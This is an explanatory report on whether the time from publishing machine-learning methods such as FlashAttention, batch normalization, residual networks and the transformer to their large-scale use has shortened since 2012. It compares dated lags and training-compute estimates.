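# Has the time from publishing a machine learning method to using it at large scale shortened since 2012?

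## The claim, the long lags before 2012, and how a lag is dated

In machine learning, programs learn a skill from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Researchers usually publish new methods as papers, and a few of these methods later reach products and very large models. A method's adoption lag is the time between its first public description and some stated level of use. Many people in the field believe that these lags have shortened a great deal since 2012, when an image classifier called AlexNet won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin and turned researchers toward neural networks.

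In *9 months since GPT-3 revolution*, the blogger anhinga-anhinga (2021) expressed the belief that the lag has shortened by comparing two methods. Convolutional networks date from 1989, more than 20 years before AlexNet used them. OpenAI's GPT-3 came only three years after the 2017 publication of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The blogger concluded that "things can really start happening very fast".

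The arithmetic is right, but the comparison uses only two methods, both famous because they succeeded, and comparisons of that kind tend to make recent lags look short. The result also depends on which events mark the start and end of each lag. People would choose different events, and the choice can easily double a lag.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in numbers that represent an image or a text, passes them through layers that multiply them by the parameters and combine the results, and outputs a prediction. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples, measures how wrong the predictions are, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps many times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A frontier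 model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release.

The amount of training compute that counts as large changes quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which covers more than 120 milestone systems, training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) and about every six months afterwards. Doubling every six months multiplies compute by roughly a thousand in five years. A run that strained the best hardware of 2012 is trivial ten years later, so a fixed threshold would not work. The first large-scale use of a method is therefore its first use in a training run near the largest of its day, or in a product with millions of users. Standard use comes later, when most new large models of the relevant kind include the method.

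### The long lags before 2012

Three methods usually stand for the slow past.

| Method | What it is | First public description | First large-scale use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | A procedure that works backward from a network's error to find how each parameter should change. | 1970; for neural networks, 1986 | 2012 (AlexNet) | 42 or 26 years |
| Convolutional network | A network that applies the same small filters at every position of an image. | 1989 | 2012 (AlexNet) | 23 years |
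| LSTM (long short-term memory) | A network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward in a gated memory. | 1997 | 2015 (Google's voice transcription) | 18 years |

Some of these years are uncertain. Backpropagation has two possible starting dates because Seppo Linnainmaa set out the calculation in a 1970 thesis in Helsinki that had nothing to do with neural networks, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 what it could do for networks. Epoch AI cites the 1986 paper. The lag is sixteen years longer if one counts Linnainmaa's thesis, a work of numerical mathematics, as the first description of a way to train networks.

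The end date for convolutional networks is open to a stronger objection. Yann LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that a cheque reader built on such networks had been in use in American banks since June 1996 and read millions of cheques a day. If that counts as a product with millions of users, the lag falls from 23 years to seven, and much of the popular contrast disappears. However, the direct users were a few dozen banks, and the system did one narrow job.

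It also did little to change how other people built vision systems. *Citations Are Late* (2026) tracks 35,265 computer-vision preprints from 2010 to 2019. In 2010, 0% relied on deep convolutional networks and 45% relied on hand-designed image features. By 2019 the figures were roughly 79% and 1%. The method was evidently useful to banks for over a decade while still missing from computer-vision research. That is a reason to prefer 2012 as the date of first large-scale use, though 1996 is also defensible.

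*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that researchers had discussed deep networks for decades, so the delay did not come from ignorance of the idea. The mainstream thought such networks were computationally impractical and lacked theoretical elegance. The paper takes 2013 as the first year of the shift to deep learning, whereas Epoch AI argues for 2010 because some systems before AlexNet already had the key features. The dividing line between the slow and fast eras is therefore uncertain by about three years, which hardly matters for lags of two decades but would matter a good deal for a method that spread within a year or two.

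A wider set of old lags comes from an essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, which KDnuggets' *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016) summarized in May 2016. Wissner-Gross took six of the most publicized advances of the previous thirty years and asked how old the key algorithm was in each case:

- ten years for a speech recognizer in 1994
- fourteen for Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997
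- seventeen for Google's translation software in 2005
- twenty for Watson, IBM's winner at the quiz show Jeopardy!, in 2011
- twenty-five for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in 2014
- twenty-three for DeepMind's Atari-playing program in 2015

The average lag is about eighteen years. Wissner-Gross wanted to show that the real bottleneck was datasets, which were less than three years old on average at the time of the advance.

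The list is a useful baseline for slow adoption, but it measures the time to a famous result, and a method can be in everyday use long before it produces one. A search algorithm can count as adopted before a chess program using it beats the world champion. Convolutional networks have a lag of 25 years in this list and 23 in the table above because Wissner-Gross ended the lag at GoogLeNet rather than AlexNet.

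The lags get longer over time, from ten years in 1994 to more than twenty in 2014 and 2015, even though the last two fall after the supposed speed-up. The reason is the choice of starting dates. For the Atari program, Wissner-Gross went back 23 years to Q-learning, the older algorithm of which DeepMind's method is a variant. DeepMind's own preprint on combining Q-learning with a deep network appeared in December 2013, little more than a year before the 2015 result. Lags will be long in every period if new systems are dated from their oldest ancestor and short if they are dated from the latest variant, so a fair comparison between periods has to apply one rule to both.

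### How FlashAttention works

FlashAttention, a 2022 method for running transformers faster, is a good test of how much the choice of dates matters, because dated documents record nearly every step of its adoption.

Attention is the operation in a transformer that lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw information from other tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of which is a list of numbers. Multiplying each query by each key gives a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax then turns the scores for each query into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the average of the values under those weights. If Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values, then the scores are S = QKᵀ, the weights are P = softmax(S) and the outputs are O = PV. For a text of N tokens, S and P each hold N × N numbers, so doubling the text's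 length quadruples their size.

Large networks train on GPUs, chips that perform many multiplications in parallel and have two main kinds of memory. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Nvidia's A100 chip has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second, and 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory beside each of its 108 processors, which moves about 19 terabytes a second. The usual way to compute attention writes all of S to the slow main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes P, and reads that back too, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

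FlashAttention cuts Q, K and V into blocks small enough for the on-chip memory and never writes the scores S or the softmax weights P to main memory. Softmax divides by a sum over the entire row of scores, so the program builds up that sum one block at a time. For each query it stores the largest score so far, m, the sum ℓ of e^(s − m) over the scores s it has seen, and the output so far. When the next block raises the largest score to m′, the program multiplies ℓ by e^(m − m′) and adds the new block's terms to get the new sum ℓ′. To update the output, it multiplies the old output by ℓ, which undoes the previous division, and by e^(m − m′). It then adds the new block's values, each weighted by its e^(s − m′), and divides the total by ℓ′. After the last block, the result is exactly what the ordinary method would have given. In training, the backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters,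 needs the weights again. FlashAttention recomputes them block by block using m and ℓ, which takes more arithmetic but less memory than storing them.

The trade greatly reduces running time. In a test by Dao and colleagues on a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives a lower general figure of two to three times the speed of the standard attention code in PyTorch, the most widely used software library for neural networks.

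FlashAttention gives the same output as standard attention, so a developer who switches to it doesn't risk the model's quality. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, notes that methods of this kind can be validated without a large training run, given enough hardware to check them on. Most new methods change the result and have to be shown to work at scale, so FlashAttention's lag should be shorter than most.

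### One method, lags from nine months to six years

Dao and colleagues posted their preprint (a paper made public before or without journal review) in May 2022. It included the first working demonstration. They reported training BERT-large, a Google language model from 2018, 15% faster than the record in MLPerf, an industry speed contest, and they released their code.

The lag could also be dated from earlier work. Five months before, Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, showed how to compute exact attention without storing the full matrix. At 16,384 tokens their algorithm cut the memory overhead 59-fold when running a model and 32-fold for the calculations that training needs, but its speed stayed within a few percent of the standard method's. The single-pass running calculation for softmax is older still. It appears in *Online normalizer calculation for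 softmax* (2018), with speed-ups of up to 1.3 times for softmax alone. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) traces softmax itself back to the physicist Gibbs in 1902. Nobody would date the lag from 1902, but a rule of using the earliest ancestor gives no reason to choose a later date.

The end date of the lag can shift just as much, depending on what counts as large-scale use. In November 2022, *Azure Collaborates with Hazy Research and NVIDIA to Achieve Unmatched MLPerf Results* (Affaticati, Doomra and colleagues, 2022) announced an MLPerf entry that Microsoft's cloud division had prepared with Tri Dao, the first author of FlashAttention. This was industrial use less than six months after FlashAttention was published, but it does not qualify as large-scale because it was a benchmark run on BERT, by then a small and old model.

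The first documented use that does is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in February 2023. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023, *LLaMA*) trained the largest, with 65.2 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 2,048 A100 chips about 21 days. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than GPT-3 took and about a fifth of the figure for PaLM, a Google model from 2022 that was among the largest then known. It is therefore fair, if slightly generous, to describe LLaMA as near the largest of its day.

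This date could be too early or too late. It could be too early because LLaMA used only part of FlashAttention. Touvron and colleagues describe an implementation from a shared code library, xformers, that was inspired by Rabe and Staats and took only the backward pass from Dao and colleagues, so a strict reader could reject it and count from a later model. The date could be too late because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish few details of their training, and any of them could have used FlashAttention in a bigger run before February 2023 without outsiders knowing. Nine months is the lag to the first large use on the public record, and that use was partial.

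A standard library included FlashAttention at almost the same time. PyTorch (2023) released version 2.0, with FlashAttention built in, on 15 March 2023, less than ten months after the preprint. Users of earlier versions had to install separate packages to get it, but from 2.0 on the library automatically selected the fastest suitable implementation. The feature was still labelled "beta", but many developers could now run FlashAttention without choosing to.

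The blogger lambpetros, in *What Actually Works*, gives a different date for FlashAttention's arrival in PyTorch, placing it at version 2.2 in January 2024, and gives the method a lag of 24 months, from the paper in May 2022 to standard practice in May 2024. According to the release note (PyTorch, 2024), version 2.2 added FlashAttention-2, a successor that runs about twice as fast. The original had already been in the library for ten months. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) appeared in July 2023, so the successor took about six months from preprint to library, not the 20 that the blog's timeline suggests. The correction matters because lambpetros argues that any method requiring new low-level GPU code needs about two years, since the code must pass slowly from research repository to library to production. Most of FlashAttention's two years came after it reached the library.

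The 24-month figure for standard use is more reliable, within a few months either way. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 11 July 2024) presented a version of FlashAttention for newer chips, and its project page calls the method "now used by most libraries". Dao co-wrote the paper, so he is not a neutral source, but a survey from the same month, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), also finds FlashAttention-2 in general use in popular training systems. Both sources describe use that was already standard. It may well have become so in 2023, since mid-2024 is only the date by which observers had recorded it.

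The table gives the lag in months for each pair of dates.

| Start | LLaMA, February 2023 | PyTorch 2.0, March 2023 | PyTorch 2.2, January 2024 | Standard use, about May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass softmax, May 2018 | 57 | 58 | 68 | 72 |
| Rabe and Staats, December 2021 | 14 | 15 | 25 | 29 |
| FlashAttention preprint, May 2022 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 24 |

All of these numbers rest on correct facts, so someone could quote nine months to show that adoption has become very fast, or six years to dispute it. Even with the start fixed at the FlashAttention preprint, the lag is either nine months or two years, depending on the end date. That is a bigger relative difference than the one between dating convolutional networks to AlexNet and to GoogLeNet.

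### The convention from here on

From here on, this report measures a lag from a method's first preprint to its first large-scale use. It also gives the date the method became standard, where the evidence allows.

The first preprint is a good starting date for a lag because it is public and describes the method in the form people later adopted. Older methods had no preprints, so their lags start at first publication; the months journals took to publish are negligible against lags of decades. If a method first appeared in a blog post or thesis, its lag starts there. This rule tends to give short lags to methods that repackage earlier work, as FlashAttention partly did, so the date of any close predecessor is worth mentioning too.

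Inclusion in a library would be the easiest end point to date, but it suits only methods that come as a piece of code, and it shows only that people could use a method. Standard use is closer to what most people mean by adoption, but it is vague, because someone has to decide which models count and when "most" of them had changed over. A method from the last year or two may not have reached that point yet. A first large-scale use is a single event, usually described in a paper.

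It is also a fragile measure, because one team can produce a short lag for a method that everyone else ignores for years. The banks' cheque readers, for example, ran for over a decade while the rest of computer vision kept designing features by hand. The second date corrects for this by recording when the method became standard. FlashAttention was published as a preprint in May 2022, was first used at large scale nine months later, in February 2023, and was standard by about May 2024, 24 months after the preprint.

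## Batch normalization and residual networks: adopted within about a year in 2015

FlashAttention dates from 2022, so its short lag is weak evidence of when lags became short. Other teams used two earlier image-recognition methods, batch normalization and residual connections, at large scale within a year of their publication in 2015, only three years after AlexNet. Both methods made networks with many layers easier to train.

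### Batch normalization

Each layer of a network receives the previous layer's outputs, called activations. Training adjusts all the layers at once, so the activations a layer receives keep shifting while it learns. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) argued that this shift slows training by forcing developers to adjust parameters in small steps.

Their remedy uses the fact that networks train on small groups of examples, called batches. For each activation x, the method computes the mean μ and variance σ² over the current batch and then rescales:

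x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. If an activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a batch of four images, the mean and variance are both 5, and the rescaled values are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The network learns γ and β along with its other parameters, so it can undo the rescaling wherever the original values worked better. After training, the network uses a fixed mean and variance instead of the current batch's, so its output for one image no longer depends on the other images in the batch.

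Ioffe and Szegedy, who worked at Google, tested batch normalization on ImageNet with a variant of GoogLeNet. The original network needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding only batch normalization reduced this to 13.3 million, and combining it with several other changes, including a learning rate five times higher, reduced it to 2.1 million. Without batch normalization, that learning rate made the parameters grow until they overflowed.

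Averaging the predictions of six such networks gave a top-5 error of 4.82%, below the previous record of 4.94%. (Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses.) The shorter training time was probably a stronger argument for the method than this small gain in accuracy.

### Residual connections

By 2015, batch normalization and better initial parameter values had made networks with tens of layers trainable. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) then reported that adding layers beyond a certain depth made a network worse. Their plain 34-layer network got 28.54% of ImageNet images wrong on its first guess, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on the images it had trained on, which rules out memorization as the cause.

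This was odd, because a 34-layer network can always match an 18-layer one if 18 of its layers are identical to the smaller network's and the other 16 pass their input through unchanged. Training failed to find even that solution.

A residual connection makes it easy to find by adding a block's input to its output:

y = x + F(x)

Here x is the input to a block of two or three layers, and F(x) is what those layers compute. The block passes x through nearly unchanged when F(x) is close to zero, whereas a plain block has to reproduce x through several multiplications. With residual connections, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, while that of the 18-layer network barely changed, at 27.88%. The connections add no parameters and almost no arithmetic, which makes it easier to attribute the improvement to them rather than to a larger model.

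He and colleagues at Microsoft then trained networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as deep as VGG, a well-known design from 2014. An ensemble of these networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the previous year's winner had an error of 6.7%, and a trained human has an error of about 5%. Residual networks also improved results on other tasks. When the team replaced VGG with a residual network inside an object detector and changed nothing else, the detector's score on a standard test showed a relative increase of 28%.

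### Lags of nine and ten months

Both papers reported record results on ImageNet, so the lag would be zero for both methods if the inventors' own results counted as adoption. A fairer end point is the first large-scale use outside the original paper.

Batch normalization reached large-scale use in the residual network. Ioffe and Szegedy posted their preprint in February 2015, and ten months later, in December, He and colleagues at a rival company reported that they had applied the method after every convolution. Their 152-layer network won the field's main contest. It was not the heaviest network of its day, but its 11.3 billion multiply-and-add operations per image were within a factor of two of the 19.6 billion needed by the largest VGG.

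Google in turn adopted residual connections, which came from Microsoft. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a translator built from stacked LSTM layers. Without residual connections, the stacks worked well up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. Residual connections let the team use eight layers to read a sentence and eight to write its translation. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced on 27 September that the system was handling all Chinese-to-English requests in Google Translate's web and mobile apps, about 18 million a day. The residual network preprint had appeared nine and a half months earlier, on 10 December 2015.

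According to Google's slides for a talk at IWSLT (2017), a translation workshop, the project began in September 2015 and took 13.5 months to launch, though the team had expected to need three years. The residual networks preprint did not exist when the project began, so the team must have added residual connections later.

Both lags would be longer if counted from close predecessors. Highway networks, from May 2015, also carried a layer's input forward, but through learned gates that could block it. Counting from them, the lag to Google Translate is 16 months. Wu and colleagues wrote that the idea had worked in many past projects. Ioffe and Szegedy acknowledged a similar "standardization layer" from 2013, which would make the lag for batch normalization almost three years. Both lags would still be far shorter than those of the older methods.

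Later large systems kept residual connections, though not always batch normalization.

| System | Date | Months after batch normalization | Months after residual networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet winner | December 2015 | 10 | – |
| Google Translate | September 2016 | not used | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 23 | 13 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | not used | 18 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 32 | 22 |

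AlphaGo Zero was a Go program that learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind (2017) announced it on 18 October 2017 and reported that it had won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues built its network from residual blocks with batch normalization (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The largest version had 40 blocks and trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

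They also found that replacing the older convolutional network with a residual one added more than 600 Elo points. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, already used the same architecture.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) puts a residual connection around every sub-layer of the transformer, but uses layer normalization instead of batch normalization. Batch normalization depends on the other examples in the batch and cannot work with a batch of one, as *Normalization Propagation* (2016) pointed out. Layer normalization, introduced in 2016, takes the mean and variance across the activations of a single example. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) lists it with residual connections as a key component of the transformer and BERT. Residual connections therefore became standard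 much more widely than batch normalization, which became standard only for image networks.

It is hard to determine the month in which either method became standard. By August 2016, *Fathom* (2016), a collection of reference workloads for deep learning, included a residual network and called the design a landmark. This shows that the design was recognized quickly, but not that most new models used it.

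### Why both methods spread quickly

The ImageNet contest made improvements easy to compare. Every team could train on the same 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the organizers scored all entries on the same hidden test images. A favorable choice of test therefore couldn't easily explain the fall in error from 6.7% to 3.57% in one year. The contest also gave competitors a deadline for responding to new results.

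Entrants in the ImageNet challenge had responded very quickly once before. Nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). That year 24 teams took part, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined.

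Checking the methods also took little compute. Kaiming He and colleagues trained networks of up to 110 layers on two GPUs, using a dataset of tiny images, and found the same benefit from depth as on ImageNet. Training the full 152-layer ImageNet network took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/50,000 of what LLaMA took, based on multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed and allowing for the backward pass.

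Training soon became faster and cheaper. NVIDIA reported that Facebook had cut the training time for a 50-layer residual network from days on a single eight-GPU machine to under an hour on 256 GPUs. By April 2018, an ImageNet run cost about $25, according to fast.ai's *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018). Both figures date from after the methods had spread, so they are only a rough guide to training time and cost in 2015. Ioffe and Szegedy had used a large distributed system at Google for their ImageNet runs.

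Outsiders could soon get working code. On 4 February 2016, eight weeks after the residual networks preprint, a post on the website of Torch, a free neural-network library, presented an implementation and investigation of the method. Writing one's own version was also easy because a residual connection is one addition and batch normalization is a short formula. FlashAttention, by contrast, required new low-level GPU code.

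These conditions helped, but they were not enough on their own. Highway networks appeared seven months before residual networks, addressed the same difficulty and could have benefited from the same contest, hardware and software. Yet AlphaGo Zero and the transformer use residual connections, which are simpler because they have no gates. On the tiny images, the best highway network had an error of 7.54%, against 6.43% for a residual network with fewer parameters. He and colleagues also noted that nobody had shown accuracy gains from highway networks with more than 100 layers. Residual networks seem to have been chosen because they offered a large, visible gain and a simpler design.

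Google adopted residual connections without a settled theory of why they worked, although a lack of theoretical elegance had counted against deep networks for decades. Kaiming He and colleagues thought it unlikely that vanishing gradients, error signals that fade on their way back through the layers, explained why their networks without these connections had failed. Wu and colleagues, however, credited residual connections with improving the flow of those signals.

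### How the wider field turned over

Contest entrants are a small and unusually competitive group. *Citations Are Late*, the 2026 study that found hand-designed image features nearly disappeared between 2010 and 2019, covers far more of computer vision.

The researchers used a keyword filter to select 19,243 of their 35,265 preprints, from the part of the field where the change took place. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, then read each title and abstract. It recorded the type of architecture, whether the method assumed that hand-designed features were necessary, whether the paper disputed that assumption, and whether it reported limitations of such features. To reduce hindsight bias, the researchers told the model to use no outside knowledge and to quote the abstract to support its judgements.

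A second model, from Google, repeated the labelling, and the two models agreed on 60% to 80% of the labels. An audit of 41 positive labels found support in the abstract for all of them. No human labelled the vision papers. The human check covered 97 abstracts about language, and the models' majority label was correct in 88% of the cases within the study's scope. Errors of this size could move the shares by several percentage points, but they could hardly account for the fall in hand-designed features from 45% of papers to 1%.

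The timing of the change is less certain than its size. Papers disputing hand-designed features became clearly more common in the first quarter of 2013, one quarter after AlexNet, and reports of the features' limitations followed in the second quarter of 2014. *Citations Are Late* gives the shares for 2010 and 2019 but not the year in which convolutional networks overtook the older approach, so the change across the field may have taken several years.

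### A single break or a continuing decline

Backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTMs took between 18 and 42 years to reach large-scale use. Batch normalization took ten months in 2015, residual connections took nine and a half, and FlashAttention took nine in 2022 and 2023. If lags had halved every three years after 2015, FlashAttention's would have been about two months. These cases fit a single drop around 2012 better than a continuing decline.

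A single drop in adoption time would also make sense, because a large enough group of researchers training large networks had to form only once. Batch normalization and residual connections solved problems that people training deep networks already had, on hardware they already owned. Convolutional networks had no such group of users in 1989 and had to wait for one to form.

The evidence so far is thin, because all three recent methods are famous successes and two come from image recognition. Planning and training a large model also takes months, so the fastest lags could stop falling even while typical ones continued to shrink. Under the single-break hypothesis, methods from the late 2010s and the 2020s, including those that spread slowly, should show no trend toward shorter lags. If the decline is continuing, the slower cases should speed up too.

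## The transformer: from a 2017 translation paper to GPT-3 in 2020

The transformer is the best-known case of fast adoption, and it helps show whether lags were still falling after 2015. Residual connections, published that year, reached Google Translate in nine and a half months. As far as public records show, the transformer took more than two years to reach a product as large as Google Translate.

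### How self-attention works

Before 2017, most neural translation systems used recurrent networks such as the LSTM. After reading each token, a recurrent network updates its state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. The state after token 500 depends on the state after token 499, so a computer has to calculate the states one after another. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that backpropagation also has to go through the states one at a time, from last to first. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and adding chips doesn't reduce the number of steps that must run in order.

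In September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translator. While writing each word, their network could draw on every word of the source sentence. The transformer keeps the attention and drops the recurrence. Its central operation is self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the same text:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

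This is the calculation that FlashAttention later made faster, written here with the division by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each query and key. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a score is a sum of dₖ products and has variance dₖ. The standard 2017 model used dₖ = 64, so a typical score has a magnitude of about 8. If one token's score is 8 higher than another's, softmax gives it e⁸ times the weight, or about 3,000 times. At such extremes, softmax barely responds to small changes in the scores, and the network learns slowly. Dividing the scores by √64 = 8 reduces the ratio to e, or about 2.7.

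Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned queries, keys and values, so different heads can capture different relations between words. In one example from *Attention Is All You Need*, many heads connect the word "making" to "more difficult" later in the sentence.

No score in QKᵀ depends on any other score, so a GPU can calculate them all at once as a matrix multiplication. A self-attention layer needs the same small number of consecutive steps for a text of any length, while a recurrent layer needs one step per token. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, but self-attention usually needed less total arithmetic than a recurrent layer for the sentences that translation systems handled in 2017, because those sentences had fewer tokens than there were numbers in each token's vector.

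Self-attention alone ignores word order, so the transformer adds numbers to each token that encode its position. To prevent the model from using the tokens it has to predict, the program also sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The model can then make a prediction at every position of a training text in a single pass. For GPT-3, OpenAI used training texts of 2,048 tokens. Writing new text remains sequential, since each new token depends on the ones before it.

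### What the 2017 paper reported

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted the transformer preprint in June 2017. They tested the model mainly on translation and scored it with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output matches human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger of their two main models scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier result, which came from an ensemble of several networks.

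The English-to-French result is less clear. The abstract and the results table give 41.8, but the text gives 41.0. The best earlier ensemble had scored 41.3, so the transformer beat it only if the higher figure is right. Both figures are higher than the score of any earlier single model.

The transformer took little compute to train. The larger model trained for 3.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs, or 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the paper's estimate. The rival ensembles had taken between 7.7 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Many university groups could have paid for that much compute.

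### Lags of two, three or five years

The table counts months from the transformer paper and, for comparison, from the 2014 paper on attention.

| Event | Date | Months after the transformer | Months after 2014 attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention for translation | September 2014 | – | 0 |
| Neural Google Translate, with LSTMs and attention | September 2016 | – | 24 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 0 | 33 |
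| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 12 | 45 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 16 | 49 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 20 | 53 |
| BERT in Google Search | October 2019 | 28 | 61 |
| Meena, a Google chatbot | January 2020 | 31 | 64 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 35 | 68 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 65 | 98 |

GPT-1 and BERT were transformers trained on ordinary text instead of translations. A translation model needs pairs of sentences that people have already translated, and the English-German dataset had only about 4.5 million pairs. OpenAI trained GPT-1 to predict the next word, and Google trained BERT to fill in missing words. Neither task needs labeled text, and the internet holds an enormous amount of unlabeled text. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success set off a "gold rush" of ever larger language models.

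The first product with millions of users on this list is Google Search, which began using BERT in October 2019, a lag of 28 months. BERT was a small model, however. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, puts the training compute for the larger version of BERT at 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/600 of GPT-3's total.

A method also counts as used at large scale once it is used in a training run near the largest of its day. The transformer met this criterion with Meena, four months before GPT-3. The blog post *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates that training Meena took 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of GPT-3's figure. The estimate assumes that Google's chips ran at a third of their rated speed, so it could easily be off by half. The lag by this criterion is 31 months, close to the 28 months by the other.

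The popular figure of three years counts from the 2017 paper to GPT-3. Counting to ChatGPT instead gives more than five years, but part of that extra time went into training OpenAI's models on human ratings of their answers, so ChatGPT's date is a poor end point for the transformer alone.

The transformer became standard for language at about the same time as it was first used at large scale. Brown and colleagues list successively larger language models, from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, and all of them are transformers. A reasonable date for standard use is therefore 2019, about two years after the preprint.

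These lags are far shorter than the 18 to 42 years of the older methods, but about three times as long as those of batch normalization and residual connections. This suggests that lags have not declined steadily. The transformer took longer partly because it replaced the whole network, whereas developers could add residual connections to a network they already had.

### The 14,000-fold increase in compute

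OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 14,000 times the 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of the 2017 model.

An increase of this size in three years is far above the normal pace. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the time needed for a 14,000-fold increase is

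t = ln(14,000) / ln(4.1) ≈ 6.8 years

A transformer of GPT-3's size would then have arrived in early 2024. The actual increase works out at about 25-fold a year.

The starting figure is uncertain, but correcting it would probably widen the gap. The 2017 estimate multiplies training time by the number of GPUs and by an optimistic speed of 9.5 trillion operations a second for each GPU. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, gives the transformer only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) With that figure, the increase to GPT-3 was about 41,000-fold and would have taken seven and a half years at the normal pace.

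Training compute could increase so fast because the first transformer used very little by the standards of its day. Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* lists a Google run from November 2016, seven months before the company's transformer paper, that searched for better image-recognition networks. It used 800 chips and 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost a hundred times the transformer's total. OpenAI estimated that training Google's recurrent production translation system took 79 petaflop/s-days, roughly 300 times the transformer's total. That estimate includes a guess about how much data Google used, so only its order of magnitude is useful.

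Large gaps in compute between systems of the same year were common. In its study of milestone systems, Epoch AI found that a separate group of very large training runs appeared in 2015 and 2016, almost all at big companies. These runs used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other notable systems of the same year. The compute used for a method can therefore grow very quickly when the method moves from ordinary systems into the larger group, even if the largest runs hardly grow.

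### Compute on GPT-3's scale in 2017

The largest training runs hardly grew between late 2017 and 2020. DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, its self-taught Go program, in October 2017, four months after the transformer preprint. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, a survey by Epoch AI, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found that AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master were the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Both used more than ten times as much compute as any model before them. They found no other model close to that scale until Meena in 2020.

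OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute (about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP), as the blogger Gwern Branwen notes in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. That is about half of GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Other estimates for AlphaGo Zero are higher, at about the same level as GPT-3.

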